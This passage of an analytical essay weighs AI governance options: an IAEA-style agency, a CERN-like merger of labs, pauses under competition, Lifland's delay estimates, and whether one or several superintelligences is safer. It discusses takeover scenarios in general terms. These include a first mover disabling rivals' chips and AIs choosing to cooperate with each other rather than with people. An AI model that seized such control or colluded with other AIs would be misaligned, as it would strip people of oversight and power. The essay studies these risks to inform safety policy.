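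Duettmann accepts that the spread of dangerous technology is a risk, but doubts that avoiding it requires a central authority. People's own AIs could find partners, negotiate and check promises, making it much easier for large groups to reach agreements. This should help when everyone would gain from a deal, but it would not stop someone who wants a catastrophe. Others would still have to detect and block that person's AI.

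Another answer is to have many AIs but put the greatest dangers under a common authority. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026), Altman told OpenAI employees in October about three proposals that the industry had discussed. The first would create an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to enforce safety standards. The second would in effect merge the main laboratories, or pool their output, in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would take away everyone else's computing power and "melt" their chips.

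Altman favored the agency and called the third proposal obviously bad. His position is consistent with his case for a trillion AIs, but it means he doesn't expect competition alone to keep people safe. If the agency could enforce its rules on everyone, the result would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. Bostrom thinks such coordination may be easier if fewer actors have advanced AI at the start. Five AI powers could set up an agency much more easily than thousands of groups that had already downloaded a superintelligence.

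### Whether competition removes the option to pause

A leader in a close race may have to choose between making its AI safe and keeping its lead. In Bostrom's example, the safety work takes six months. He thinks the problem is worst if developers can't design the safety mechanism until the AI exists.

Despite close competition, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no safety incident had prompted it.

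The six-week delay contradicts the strongest reading of Bostrom's claim, that a company in a tight race can't slow down at all. It is longer than the 30 days that separated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from Fable 5 that summer. But Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so its AI could keep improving. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the team thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

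If the estimate is about right, Anthropic could afford the delay because it cost so little of its lead. A company one month ahead would still be almost one month ahead afterwards. Pauses that hold back capabilities for longer are much more expensive:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
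| A 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are also median estimates from Lifland, and they assume that developers keep to the wait throughout the takeoff. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei wants legislation to impose the longer wait on American companies, but even the longer wait would gain less time than the six months in Bostrom's example.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says AI development needs to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates why a company might refuse to stop alone. If it expects an 80% chance of a good outcome when it builds the AI quickly and 60% when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.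 But every company may see itself as the careful one, and all of them would then continue, even if each would prefer that everybody stopped.

Companies can escape this only by slowing down together. Altman told employees in 2026 that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and try to coordinate with other laboratories, though Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* notes that antitrust law could be an obstacle. In October he said OpenAI couldn't let competitors gain on it for now. 龙 reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a joint standards body to support independent evaluators inside each company, but they still disagree about whether the body should test models itself.

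A law could make all American companies slow down at once, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. This fits Bostrom's claim. Competitors can still pause briefly, but the long pauses that safety may require depend on an agreement, which gets harder to reach as the number of competitors grows. With thousands of groups working on a published model, a long pause would be almost impossible.

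Competition can also improve safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices put pressure on the others. When new employees chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. He notes Amodei's admission that a company can set a good example without being in the lead. The objection is convincing against a company that speeds up the race to gain influence, but not against one that shares safety methods without sharing capabilities. Bostrom similarly favored openness about safety methods and goals, despite worrying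 about openness in general. Universities are well placed to share safety methods because they can publish their research without having a powerful model to sell.

### When several are safer, and when one is

The choice also depends on how long the danger lasts. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if conflict between superintelligences is persistent enough, people might be safer taking a single gamble on one of them. As an illustration, suppose that a single superintelligence either turns out well or causes a catastrophe at once, while several start out safe but bring a constant yearly risk of a catastrophic war. The table gives the number of years until the total risk from several is as high as the risk from one:

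| Chance that one superintelligence turns out well | With a 1% yearly risk from several | With a 5% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 229 years | 45 years |
| 50% | 69 years | 14 years |
| 80% | 22 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 5 years | 1 year |

If alignment is likely to fail, several superintelligences give people decades to find a lasting settlement. If a single superintelligence would almost certainly turn out well, several are safer only if their competition is very short or very peaceful. Whether a single one turns out well also depends on who owns it, so a dictator's superintelligence wouldn't belong in this second case even if it were extremely well aligned.

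Several superintelligences are safer than one when different developers build them by different methods, when the systems can block each other's attacks, and when people still control enough law, property and hardware to be useful allies. They are also safer when a few aligned systems can win guarantees for people without a war. One is safer when a single attacker could cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop, when AIs would rather cooperate with each other than with people, or when alignment needs a long pause that competitors won't agree to. Even then, one is safer only if it is very likely to be aligned and to answer to more than a small group.

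An open takeoff does well at preventing a monopoly but badly on several of the other conditions. It would give many people access to a superintelligence, but their systems would probably share flaws, and any of the thousands of operators could retrain a copy for an attack or refuse to join a pause. A handful of separately built systems under enforceable common rules would avoid more of these problems but would leave power with fewer people than OpenAI's founders wanted.
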